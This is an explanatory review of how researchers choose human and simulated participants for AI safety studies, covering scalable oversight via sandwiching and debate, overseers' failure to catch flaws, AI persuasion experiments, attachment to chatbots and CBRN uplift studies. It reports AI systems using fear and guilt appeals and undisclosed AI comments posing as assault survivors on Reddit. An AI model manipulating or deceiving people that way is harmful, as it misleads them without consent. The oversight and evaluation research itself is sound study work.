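Paying for expert raters helps only while experts can tell whether a system's output is correct. If an AI system writes a proof or a program that no available specialist can fully check, someone still has to decide whether to rely on it. This is the problem of scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

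Even the best experts in a field may have to oversee AI work that is beyond any expert. Researchers can't easily study this kind of oversight, because nobody can say whether an overseer was right to accept the work. They instead ask non-experts to oversee a model on a task that experts can still check.

### The sandwiching design

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021. Its name, sandwiching, refers to the model's ability, which lies between that of two groups of people. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, explain it with the example of medical advice:

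1. Researchers choose a task at which a model could outperform a typical person but not a specialist, such as answering medical questions.
2. People without medical training try to get reliable advice from the model. They may cross-examine it or retrain it, but they can't ask a clinician or look anything up in the medical literature.
3. They stop when they are convinced that the advice is reliable.
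4. Clinicians check the advice and compare the model with one that clinicians have supervised themselves.
5. If the non-experts were wrong to be convinced, the researchers change the method of supervision and start again.

The aim is a method that works on the first attempt, so that people could use it where no expert can do step 4.

The non-experts in this design stand in for future experts. This assumes that the gap between a layperson and today's model resembles the gap between an expert and a stronger model. But in medicine, for example, a layperson lacks the vocabulary and doesn't know what a normal case looks like. A doctor supervising a superior system would have both kinds of knowledge but might be unable to follow a very long chain of reasoning. A method that makes up for the layperson's missing knowledge may not help the doctor follow that reasoning.

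Some studies keep all three parties. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts guide a model as it writes software requirements, and an expert evaluates the result. Many others, including Bowman and colleagues' own experiment, replace the experts with an answer key. This saves money but limits the research to questions with one known answer.

### Asking the model questions

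Bowman and colleagues hired ten workers through the data-labelling company Surge AI, five for each of two tasks. One group answered difficult exam questions from many subjects, and the other answered questions about a 5,000-word story with only five minutes to look at it. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting with a language model and another 100 alone.

On the exam questions, people scored 57% alone and 75% with the model, while the model's best score by itself was 66%. On the stories, people scored 49% alone and 77% with the model, while the model's best score was 67%. People working with the model did better than either did alone, but scored below the published estimates for experts, which are 90% on the exam questions and about 94% on the stories.

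These averages cover only eight people. The researchers dropped the best participant in each group because those two had scored 84% and 89% without help, and the design requires overseers who know less than the model. They also told participants the right answer after each question, which nobody could do for a real overseer.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Their less encouraging explanation for the exam results is that participants may have succeeded by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy can let a person and a model together score higher than either would alone without anyone detecting an error, but the advantage shrinks as models learn what people know.

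Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, with questions chosen to be hard for people without specialist knowledge. In the first, 192 Prolific members each answered four questions, and the model's initial answer was right for three of them. The participants scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by always accepting its initial answer.

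In the second experiment, 106 freelancers from the hiring platform Upwork spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions after reading the model's answer. The half who also received the model's suggestions about what to check scored 73%, and the others scored 74%, again no better than the model's 75%. Research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, perhaps because they took any fact that supported part of the answer as support for all of it. Ten people who worked without AI scored 73% on average, and two of them outscored all 106 people who had seen the model's answers. This is weak evidence, from only ten people, that some overseers may do better if they form a view before seeing the model's answer.

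### Judging a debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge chooses between them. Researchers hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, created the gap in knowledge by letting debaters read a science-fiction story while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had verified. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve belonged to New York University's debate team and six to the research team. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges' accuracy did not differ between the two methods.

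In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from AI debaters by selecting their most persuasive arguments. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% without either. The researchers trained 30 annotators and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their answers. This procedure probably removed weaker participants, whereas Bowman and colleagues had removed their strongest, so the two studies used different kinds of non-experts as stand-ins.

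More recent studies used judges who saw the same question as the debaters but knew less about the subject and often started with a mistaken belief. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 Prolific members to find 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Debate raised their accuracy on factual claims from 63% to 70%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged. Judges with mainstream views gained as much from debate as the sceptics did, but consultancy lowered their accuracy from 63% to 56%.

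In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people on Prolific to judge claims about little-known technologies. About half began with a false belief about the technology in general. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, and fell slightly with consultancy. The rise is statistically significant, but accuracy started below 50%, so random guessing after the debate would also have raised it. With roughly 100 people in each condition, a final score of 58% isn't clearly better than chance.

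| Study and judges | What the judges lacked | Without help, or before it | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | The story | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, people | The story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, models | The story | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues, people | Knowledge of COVID-19 research | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
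| Carro and colleagues, people | Knowledge of the technology | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

Debate beat consultancy in every row, though the difference in the last row could be chance. But consultancy is easy to beat, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, which a real assistant doesn't do. A harder baseline lets the adviser choose its own answer. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published method that had beaten this baseline with human judges and a leading model as adviser. The two newer debate studies didn't test against it, because both assigned the adviser's answer.

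### Models in place of human judges

A language model can judge thousands of debates in the time it takes to recruit one person. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used models in place of human judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and reading. Debate clearly beat having the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge's disadvantage was in skill rather than information, debate helped little or not at all. Kenton and colleagues suspected that models trained mostly to answer questions were unfamiliar with judging debates, and called for comparisons with human judges.

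Comparisons so far conflict on whether models are better or worse judges than people. Khan and colleagues' human judges beat the models by 12 points after a debate. In Rahman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o did as well as people, at 70%, and reached 78.5% when given personas that matched the participants' backgrounds and beliefs.

Higher accuracy may be welcome in an overseer, but it doesn't make the model a better stand-in for a person. The persona-prompted judges agreed with the human judges on only 66% of claims, compared with 68% for the model without personas. If a person is right 70% of the time, a model is right 78.5% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on

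0.70 × 0.785 + 0.30 × 0.215 ≈ 61%

of true-or-false claims. The personas therefore matched people's judgements only slightly more often than two unrelated judges would have.

Another difference, reported by Carro and colleagues, is that their model judges usually knew the answers already. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 85% before the debate and 79% after it, a drop that could be due to chance, while GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%. Results from such judges can't show how much a debate helps somebody who doesn't know the answer.

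The researchers tried to correct for this by telling half the models to hold a false belief. This brought Claude's starting score down to 52%, close to that of many human groups, but this was an average of judges who were right 91% of the time and judges who were right 13% of the time. After the debate, Claude's score was 51%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, with the same kind of instructions, rose from 50% to 60%. A researcher who tested only one of these models could have concluded that debate works or that it does nothing, depending on the model.

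Model judges are still useful for finding faults in a procedure before people try it, and they matter in their own right if a developer intends to use them as overseers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies that use, with a judge that scores another model's answers for training. It also cites a finding by Engels and colleagues that, across four games, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger. That is a reason to test several capability gaps between the judge and the overseen system, whether the judge is a person or a model, before assuming that a result will hold for a larger gap.

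### How experts differ from these judges

Hiding a story from the judge creates a gap in information rather than skill. An ordinary reader can understand the right passage once a debater quotes it, but seeing the decisive line of a proof doesn't help someone who can't follow the mathematics. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their experts and non-experts differed only in access to information, and that the method depended on verified quotations. Without those, a debater could have invented a different story, and the judge couldn't have known. The five-minute limit in Bowman and colleagues' reading task has a similar weakness, because it restricts readers' time rather than their ability.

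Experts also bring habits from their work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes a study in which people with subject knowledge oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading all the tests themselves and comparing the marks. This is a good way to find errors, but it saves no time and is impossible for overseers who can't do the task, as may be true of future overseers. In that one respect, laypeople may represent future overseers better than today's experts do.

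Pay and instructions also affect how carefully people check answers. Recchia and colleagues told their participants that the model was sometimes wrong, and paid the Upwork freelancers $17.50 a question. A later group could earn another $15 for each correct answer. Few doctors or programmers get 20 minutes and a cash bonus to check one piece of advice. But they may lose a patient or a job if they miss something serious, which crowdworkers don't risk. At least one of the freelancers had somebody else do the work. Paid non-experts could therefore be more or less careful than professionals.

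Researchers also can't check the results against established practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using these oversight methods in production. It also found no research on how people could keep up with very large volumes of AI output, which a study can't test by having a judge read one debate at leisure.

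### Professionals who rely on AI advice

Medicine is a better test than the economists' games of whether expertise protects people from an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

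| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

With correct advice, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a study without wrong advice would have made novices look like good stand-ins for experts. Wrong advice misled all three groups, but the most experienced radiologists were still right more than twice as often as the novices. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that juniors and non-specialists agreed with wrong AI outputs more often than others did. A non-expert sample is therefore likely to underestimate how many errors today's experts catch.

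Professionals can also make too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. As in Recchia and colleagues' study of laypeople, people using the model did worse than the model alone. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that human–AI teams did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

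Most of this evidence comes from staged cases, and people may behave differently at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial with real consultations that detected no sign in physicians' notes that they had adopted the chatbot's content. This is reassuring about copying, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the physicians would have caught. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following bad advice from failing to act because the AI didn't flag a problem. Physicians' notes might not reveal the second kind of mistake.

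Programmers who supervise AI agents face the same danger, because a program can contain a defect that causes no visible failure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the output, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed these defects. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied greatly. Researchers therefore can't just measure activity or confidence instead of counting the defects people find. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most controlled studies of oversight still rely on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures like these.

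The radiology result suggests that a team able to afford only a few experts should have them judge some of the same items as the non-experts. These should include items on which the AI is wrong, because that is where the two groups differ.

### When flawed outputs are rare

Even an overseer with the right skills can look much better in an experiment than at work. Many experiments make half the answers wrong so that participants can't succeed by always agreeing, but flawed outputs may be far less common in real use.

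Suppose an overseer catches 80% of flawed outputs and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. For 1,000 outputs, the results would be:

| | Half are flawed | 1% are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs | 500 | 10 |
| Flawed outputs flagged | 400 | 8 |
| Sound outputs flagged | 50 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 89% | about 7% |
| Flawed outputs accepted | 100 | 2 |
| All decisions that are right | 85% | 90% |

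In general, if c is the share of flawed outputs that the overseer catches, w the share of sound outputs wrongly flagged, and p the share of all outputs that are flawed, then

share of flags that are right = c × p / (c × p + w × (1 − p)).

The overseer is equally skilled in both columns, but when flaws are rare, false alarms outnumber correct flags. If 1% of outputs are flawed, the overseer can wrongly flag no more than about 0.8% of sound outputs for at least half the flags to be correct. The same problem can arise when researchers screen online surveys for AI agents.

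The problem is hard to see in overall accuracy, which rises from 85% to 90% as flaws become rare, even though someone who accepted everything without reading it would then be right 99% of the time. Debate has the same problem. Suppose judges are right 84% of the time whichever side is true, and the AI's own answer is right 99% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, the judges will reject about 8 of the 10 wrong ones and 158 of the 990 right ones. Using the debate as the final decision would therefore make the answers worse.

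The overseer in the table can still be useful. The 107 flagged outputs contain eight of the ten flaws, so a second, more careful review would cover only about a tenth of the work. Such an overseer may be well worth using if a single flaw could kill a patient, but would not be if every flag stopped a hospital's software for a day.

Researchers should therefore report separately the share of flawed outputs that overseers catch and the share of sound outputs they wrongly flag. Readers can then calculate how overseers would perform at the rate of flaws they expect. This calculation assumes that overseers behave the same way when flaws are rare, which may not be true. They may check less carefully after reading 200 sound outputs, or demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm if they know that flaws are rare.

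Testing this directly takes many outputs. If 1% are flawed, a set of 1,000 contains only ten flawed outputs, and an observed catch rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 25 points. It takes less work to estimate the catch rate from a set with many flaws, and the false alarm rate from a long run of mostly sound work. Placing a few known flaws late in that run would show whether the overseers were still paying attention.

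## Choosing participants for studies of persuasion, attachment and misuse

In studies of persuasion, attachment and misuse, the harm is a change in a person, as when a voter adopts a false belief, a lonely user comes to depend on a chatbot, or a would-be attacker learns to do something dangerous. Researchers need different evidence for these harms than for an overseer's errors, which they can count by checking each decision against an answer key. The people who matter most here are also the hardest to study, either because they avoid research or because taking part could endanger them or others.

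### Paid participants in persuasion experiments

The target population for a claim about persuasion is everyone a political campaign, company or fraudster could reach with a chatbot, but most large experiments use online panels. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 Prolific members as the people to be persuaded. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

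A claim that AI persuades better than people also depends on which people do the persuading, so the human persuaders are stand-ins too. AI beat every group, but by different margins:

| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific members | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament on Prolific | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |

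The debaters, who included four world champions, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research time. If the team had tested only ordinary Prolific members, they would have correctly found that AI was ahead but overstated its lead over skilled people by almost 80%.

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, tried to make crowdworkers better stand-ins for motivated persuaders by paying them for success. They recruited 1,242 Americans on Prolific, some to answer a ten-question quiz and others to steer them towards right or wrong answers. The most persuasive people and the most accurate quiz takers earned a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet still persuaded quiz takers more often than the human persuaders did, both when it argued for right answers and when it argued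 for wrong ones. However, a bonus can increase effort without improving skill. Hackenburg and colleagues offered their ordinary Prolific members a similar bonus, and those members did worse than every group chosen for ability or experience.

Results also depend on who is being persuaded. In the same experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among participants whose initial support for a proposal was low relative to the sample, and 3.7 points among those whose support was high, perhaps because supporters had less room to increase their support. AI's lead was also slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue. A panel with unusually many opponents of a proposal could therefore exaggerate AI's advantage in a population that mostly supports it, unless researchers reweight the results.

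Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind recruited more widely for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), testing Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 crowdworkers in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants either discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model or read a set of one-sided cards. The outcomes ranged from a change of belief to giving up part of a bonus. All of them differed between countries, mostly because India differed from the other two. On health and public policy, for example, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action or a payment, although their beliefs strengthened less often.

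Akbulut and colleagues sensibly caution that results from one region may not hold in another, but their country comparison doesn't establish this. They pooled the experimental conditions within each country, so the comparison shows only that Indian participants committed themselves more often, which they might also have done after reading the cards. To find out whether the model's effect varies by country, researchers have to measure the difference between the model and the cards in each country, then compare those differences.

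### Attention, self-reports and fading effects

Researchers pay panel members for their attention and often enforce it through the study's design. Schoenegger and colleagues required quiz takers paired with a persuader to stay on each question for at least two minutes, and Akbulut and colleagues required at least five exchanges with the model. Hackenburg and colleagues let people leave after two exchanges, but the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the team excluded anyone who failed an automated check of engagement.

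Paying participants for their attention probably helps AI persuaders more than human ones. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Someone glancing at a phone on a bus is unlikely to read several messages as long as the AI's, so its lead may be smaller there.

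Even an accurately measured effect applies only to people who take part in the conversation. Suppose a campaign's chatbot messages a million people, and 2% of them talk to it long enough for their views to shift by 10 points. If nobody else's views change, the average shift across the million is 0.2 points. The 2% who engage may also be easier or harder to persuade than panel members.

Self-reported attitudes may also be unreliable. A participant who moves a slider from 40 to 55 may have changed her mind, or may be giving the answer she thinks the researchers want. Choices involving real money are more convincing evidence. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and asked how much of it they would donate to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. But the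 sum was small and participants had only just received it, so the result may not carry over to a monthly donation or a vote.

Most persuasion studies end too soon to show whether an effect lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 of them rated the policies a third time. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be due to chance. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. The researchers argue that politeness or inattention can't easily explain effects that last for months. That is reasonable for the 1.9 points that remained, but the other 11 could have been politeness, or real changes of mind that wore off.

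### Persuading people who don't know they are in a study

Field experiments avoid the problem of paying participants for their attention by studying people in their ordinary lives. In an experiment that became public in 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich spent several months posting on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The team posted more than a thousand AI-written comments without disclosing that an AI had written them. Posters on the forum award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. According to the team's draft paper, the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones.

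The main objections were ethical. Nobody had consented, and in some comments the AI claimed to be a survivor of sexual assault or a trauma counsellor. For other comments, a model first guessed the poster's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts. The forum's moderators complained, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

The experiment is also weaker evidence than its setting suggests. People who post on Change My View have asked to be argued with, so they may be more open to persuasion than most people. The team randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI comment, but the human comments were whatever other users had happened to write. Some of the gap between AI and human comments could come from which posts people chose to answer and how quickly they answered. Users also give deltas publicly, as a courtesy, soon after reading a comment,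 and nobody checked whether their new opinions lasted. The result is consistent with the panel studies' finding that AI can out-argue ordinary people in writing, but it can't show by how much.

Researchers can get closer to ordinary life with less serious deception. They could recruit people for a month-long study of messaging, tell them that some messages will come from an AI trying to persuade them, and let them ignore any of the messages. Participants would still know about the study, but the researchers would learn how many of them read the messages.

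### Simulated targets of persuasion

Manipulation can't harm a language model, which makes simulated targets attractive for this research, but they can be much easier to persuade than people. Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, put about 1,200 Americans and two equally large sets of simulated participants through the same chats and texts about climate change and plastic waste. One simulated set had personas based on the real participants, and the other had invented personas. In one comparison, intentions to help the environment rose by 0.7 points out of 100 among the real participants, 10.7 among the simulated participants based on them, and 18.7 among those with invented personas.

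The questionnaire also asked about participants' current use of single-use plastic. A short chat can't change what people have already been doing, and the human answers hardly moved, but the simulated answers shifted by 17 to 21 points.

These errors can also affect the design of a human study. Doudkin and colleagues used 15,000 simulated conversations to narrow seven persuasion strategies down to four. When they tried those four on people, only one had a detectable effect on intentions. The effect was small and appeared only in a chat that adapted to the participant. The human trial didn't test the three discarded strategies, one of which might have worked better on people.

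A model given a detailed persona may still change its opinions more readily than a person would. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the demographic and personality profiles of 341 people from an earlier experiment on political beliefs. Each model rated a statement, received the same ratings from others that the real participant had seen, and could then revise its own. The models generally changed their ratings more than the people had. Eleven of the 12 also followed the other ratings more closely than people did, although for three of the 11 the difference could be due to chance.

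A simulated target can change how the persuader behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found that manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, were more common in simulated conversations than in conversations with people. A test that uses only simulated targets could therefore overestimate both how often a model tries to manipulate its users and how often it succeeds.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tried to build a more realistic target of persuasion in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. Their system, PersuasionTrace, asks people to rate their belief in a claim after every message. The researchers sorted the ratings of 84 people into two groups. One group of 44 ended about 4 points out of 100 closer to the persuader's position. The other 40 ended about 44 points closer, after a large early shift and a partial retreat. The average for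 all 84, about 23 points, describes neither group well.

The simulated target in PersuasionTrace keeps an explicit record of its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which a change to one belief affects others. If the claim is that social media make people stupid, for instance, a linked belief might be that short videos reduce attention span. The target handles each message in three steps:

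1. A language model splits the message into separate arguments and estimates which beliefs each one supports or undermines, and how strongly.
2. The program adjusts the probabilities by a fixed rule. The rule also depends on whether the persona responds more to logic, emotion or authority.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

A language model still assesses the arguments and writes the words, but the rule determines how far the beliefs move.

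On a 100-point scale of human-likeness, this target scored 81, real people scored 80 and a plainly prompted model scored 65. But the judge was a language model, and a simulated person can sound human even if its beliefs don't change as a real person's would. Moore and colleagues therefore also compared each target's final beliefs with those of real people who had started with similar ones. The average error was 0.143 for the structured target and 0.145 for the plainly prompted model. The test covered only one claim and 76 people, and the researchers treat the tiny difference as a pilot result.

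The two targets differed more clearly when the persuader just repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. Repetition moved the plain model further than real arguments from GPT-5 did, but it moved the structured target less. When the researchers ranked six persuaders, the one that only repeated itself came second against the plain model and last against the structured target. They didn't test it on people, but it seems very unlikely to persuade them better than most leading models would.

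A developer who tests persuaders on models simply prompted to play people may reward tactics that would fail on real people. The same test could miss tactics that work only on real people, such as building trust over several weeks. Simulated targets are more useful for learning what a persuader will say than for measuring whether anyone would believe it.

### Attachment to a chatbot

Claims about attachment mainly concern the small part of the public who use a chatbot most or have few others to talk to. In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI published a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 participants. They randomly assigned people to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot, or about 11 per person per day. Those who used it more tended to report more loneliness and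 dependence, and less time with other people.

The trial randomized the kind of conversation but not the amount of use, so it can't show that heavy use made anyone lonely. Lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

Most of the recruits were using the chatbot daily because a study had asked them to, so they probably didn't resemble the heaviest users either. Suppose one in 100 users is strongly attached to a chatbot. A trial of 981 people would include about ten of them, or roughly one in each of the nine groups, even if they were as willing to take part as everyone else. If none of the ten came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm among strongly attached users could still be as high as 26%.

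OpenAI also analysed real ChatGPT use through an automated review of more than three million conversations and a survey of over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content, so an average over all users, or over the trial's 981 recruits, can look harmless even if a few people are in trouble. The analysis included heavy users, whom the trial mostly lacked, but it had no random assignment, and conversation records don't show the rest of a person's life. Very high use was associated with self-reported dependence in both studies. Neither study randomized the amount of use, so their agreement doesn't show whether heavy use causes dependence or dependence causes heavy use.

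A better trial would start with people who already use a chatbot heavily. With their consent, a company could find them through its usage records and randomly assign some a modest change, such as reminders to take a break or a less intimate style of conversation. Taking the chatbot away would be a stronger test, but it could distress the people the study is meant to protect.

### Volunteers in place of attackers

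Misuse studies try to learn about people who would use AI to cause serious harm. These people are rare and secretive, and no responsible researcher would help them practise, so researchers recruit volunteers instead. The volunteers either write a plan that nobody will carry out or attempt a harmless task that needs similar skills.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest such studies, which Amazon ran on an unreleased model. The researchers tested whether non-experts wrote better plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks with the model than with an ordinary search engine. They invited over 7,000 people through professors, university mailing lists and social media. More than 2,000 registered and answered questions about their studies and their experience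 with language models. After manual checks, the study had 527 usable "red teams", its term for the participants who played attackers, or about one in 13 of the people invited.

In three of the four weapon categories, participants needed at least one relevant college course but couldn't have a degree in the subject. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with less training because they could not act on a model's instructions. They excluded people with more training because they are already capable, and argued that including them would inflate the measured effect of AI. That second argument is doubtful, since expertise spread evenly across the groups would raise the scores in all of them and largely cancel out when the groups are compared. The researchers also give a better reason, which is that companies' safety policies focus on whether AI newly enables non-experts. But the result then applies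 only to beginners with a little training. A graduate who has most of the necessary skills might gain either more or less from a model than these beginners do.

### Skill, motivation and persistence

Volunteers may do worse than real attackers. In the Amazon study they had six hours to write a first plan, while a real attacker might spend months, and they had a one-page profile of an invented attacker instead of a motive of their own. But they had advantages a lone attacker would lack, including an example plan to follow, a facilitator who checked on their progress, and a review of each plan for completeness. They also never had to put a plan into practice, so experts could only estimate whether it would work. These differences affect everyone's scores, and they distort the measured benefit of AI if they affect people with the model more or less than people without it.

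The gap between people with and without AI help can plausibly narrow when they keep trying. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless procedure. Three of the five with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, four with ChatGPT and three without it had finished. The groups were tiny, and an expert helped people who were stuck.

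A simple model shows how much this could matter. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and an attacker gives up after a failure with probability q, then

chance of eventual success = s / (s + (1 − s) × q).

Suppose AI raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 1% to 5%. Volunteers who try once will succeed five times as often with AI, a difference of 4 percentage points. For an attacker who has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, AI raises the chance of eventual success from about 50% to 84%, which is 1.7 times as high and a difference of 34 points. A study that allows only one attempt can therefore overstate the ratio and understate the difference for persistent attackers. The model assumes that attackers never learn from failure, run out of money or get caught.

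*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* suggests accounting for attackers' persistence with a larger sample. If an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, the group with AI should have at least 100 people. This makes it more likely that somebody will succeed, but 100 people who each try once are not equivalent to one person who tries 100 times and learns from the mistakes. Letting some participants try again would test persistence more directly.

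Bonuses could give participants something like an attacker's determination, but they may also attract people who care only about the money. The Los Alamos team thinks a truly representative sample is probably impossible. Researchers can still recruit people with different levels of skill and randomly vary the time they get. If AI's benefit changes little across these groups, it is more likely to be similar for an attacker.

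### What to disclose about the participants

Developers often publish the results of misuse tests when they release a model. Some report that the model scored above the human average without explaining how expert those humans were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The first version covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and an appendix adds preliminary guidance on human uplift studies.

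Under the standard, a report that compares a model with people should describe who those people were and how the researchers recruited them. It should give their scores, explain how their test differed from the model's, and describe how the researchers got them to perform. If the report has no human comparison, it should explain why and offer a different kind of comparison. If people graded the answers, it should describe the graders, how they graded and how much they agreed.

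McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving details that could help an attacker to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from that body. Recruitment details seldom need this protection. An uplift study should report dropouts and unusable work separately for participants with and without the model, since uneven losses can bias the comparison despite randomization.

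## Using language models in place of survey and experiment participants

The simulated targets in persuasion studies changed their minds much more readily than people did. Most silicon subjects have a simpler task, such as answering a questionnaire or responding to one short text. An AI company might use them to test whether people would trust a support chatbot less if every reply carried a warning label. The simulation would take an afternoon, but the company would then have to decide how much to trust the results.

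### How researchers make silicon subjects

The cheapest method is a persona prompt. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) used one prompt for each answer that a human participant had given. The prompt described the participant's political affiliation and, where known, their age, gender and education, then presented the news headline they had seen. The model rated how accurate the headline seemed, using a whole number from 0 to 10. The prompt included none of the participant's other answers, so participants with the same profile got the same prediction.

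A digital twin requires much more information from the person it imitates. Hullman and colleagues describe two large digital twin projects. Park and colleagues simulated about 1,000 people from in-depth interviews, and Toubia and colleagues built twins of 2,058 people from their answers to a long series of survey questions.

Researchers can also fine-tune a model on human answers, which means continuing its training on them. Binz and colleagues made Centaur this way, using data from psychology experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies it had never seen, the model's predictions were 36% better aligned with the distribution of human answers than before fine-tuning.

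Using language models in place of human participants became popular in 2023. Argyle and colleagues gave a model the backgrounds of real survey respondents and called the results silicon samples. Horton treated models as simulated economic agents and assigned them money, preferences and information. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies*, proposed "Turing Experiments", in which a model plays the participants of a known study. They wanted the training data to contain no results from that study, because the model might otherwise repeat them. They also found that some simulated participants were more accurate than people. Carro and colleagues later had the same problem with model judges that already knew the answers.

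### Evidence in favour

The strongest evidence comes from experiments on American opinion. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples, covering 476 effects and 105,165 participants. They gave GPT-4 each experiment's materials, had it answer as many kinds of Americans would, and subtracted the average answer in one condition from the average in another. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as good as human forecasters' predictions. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't have relied only on memorized results.

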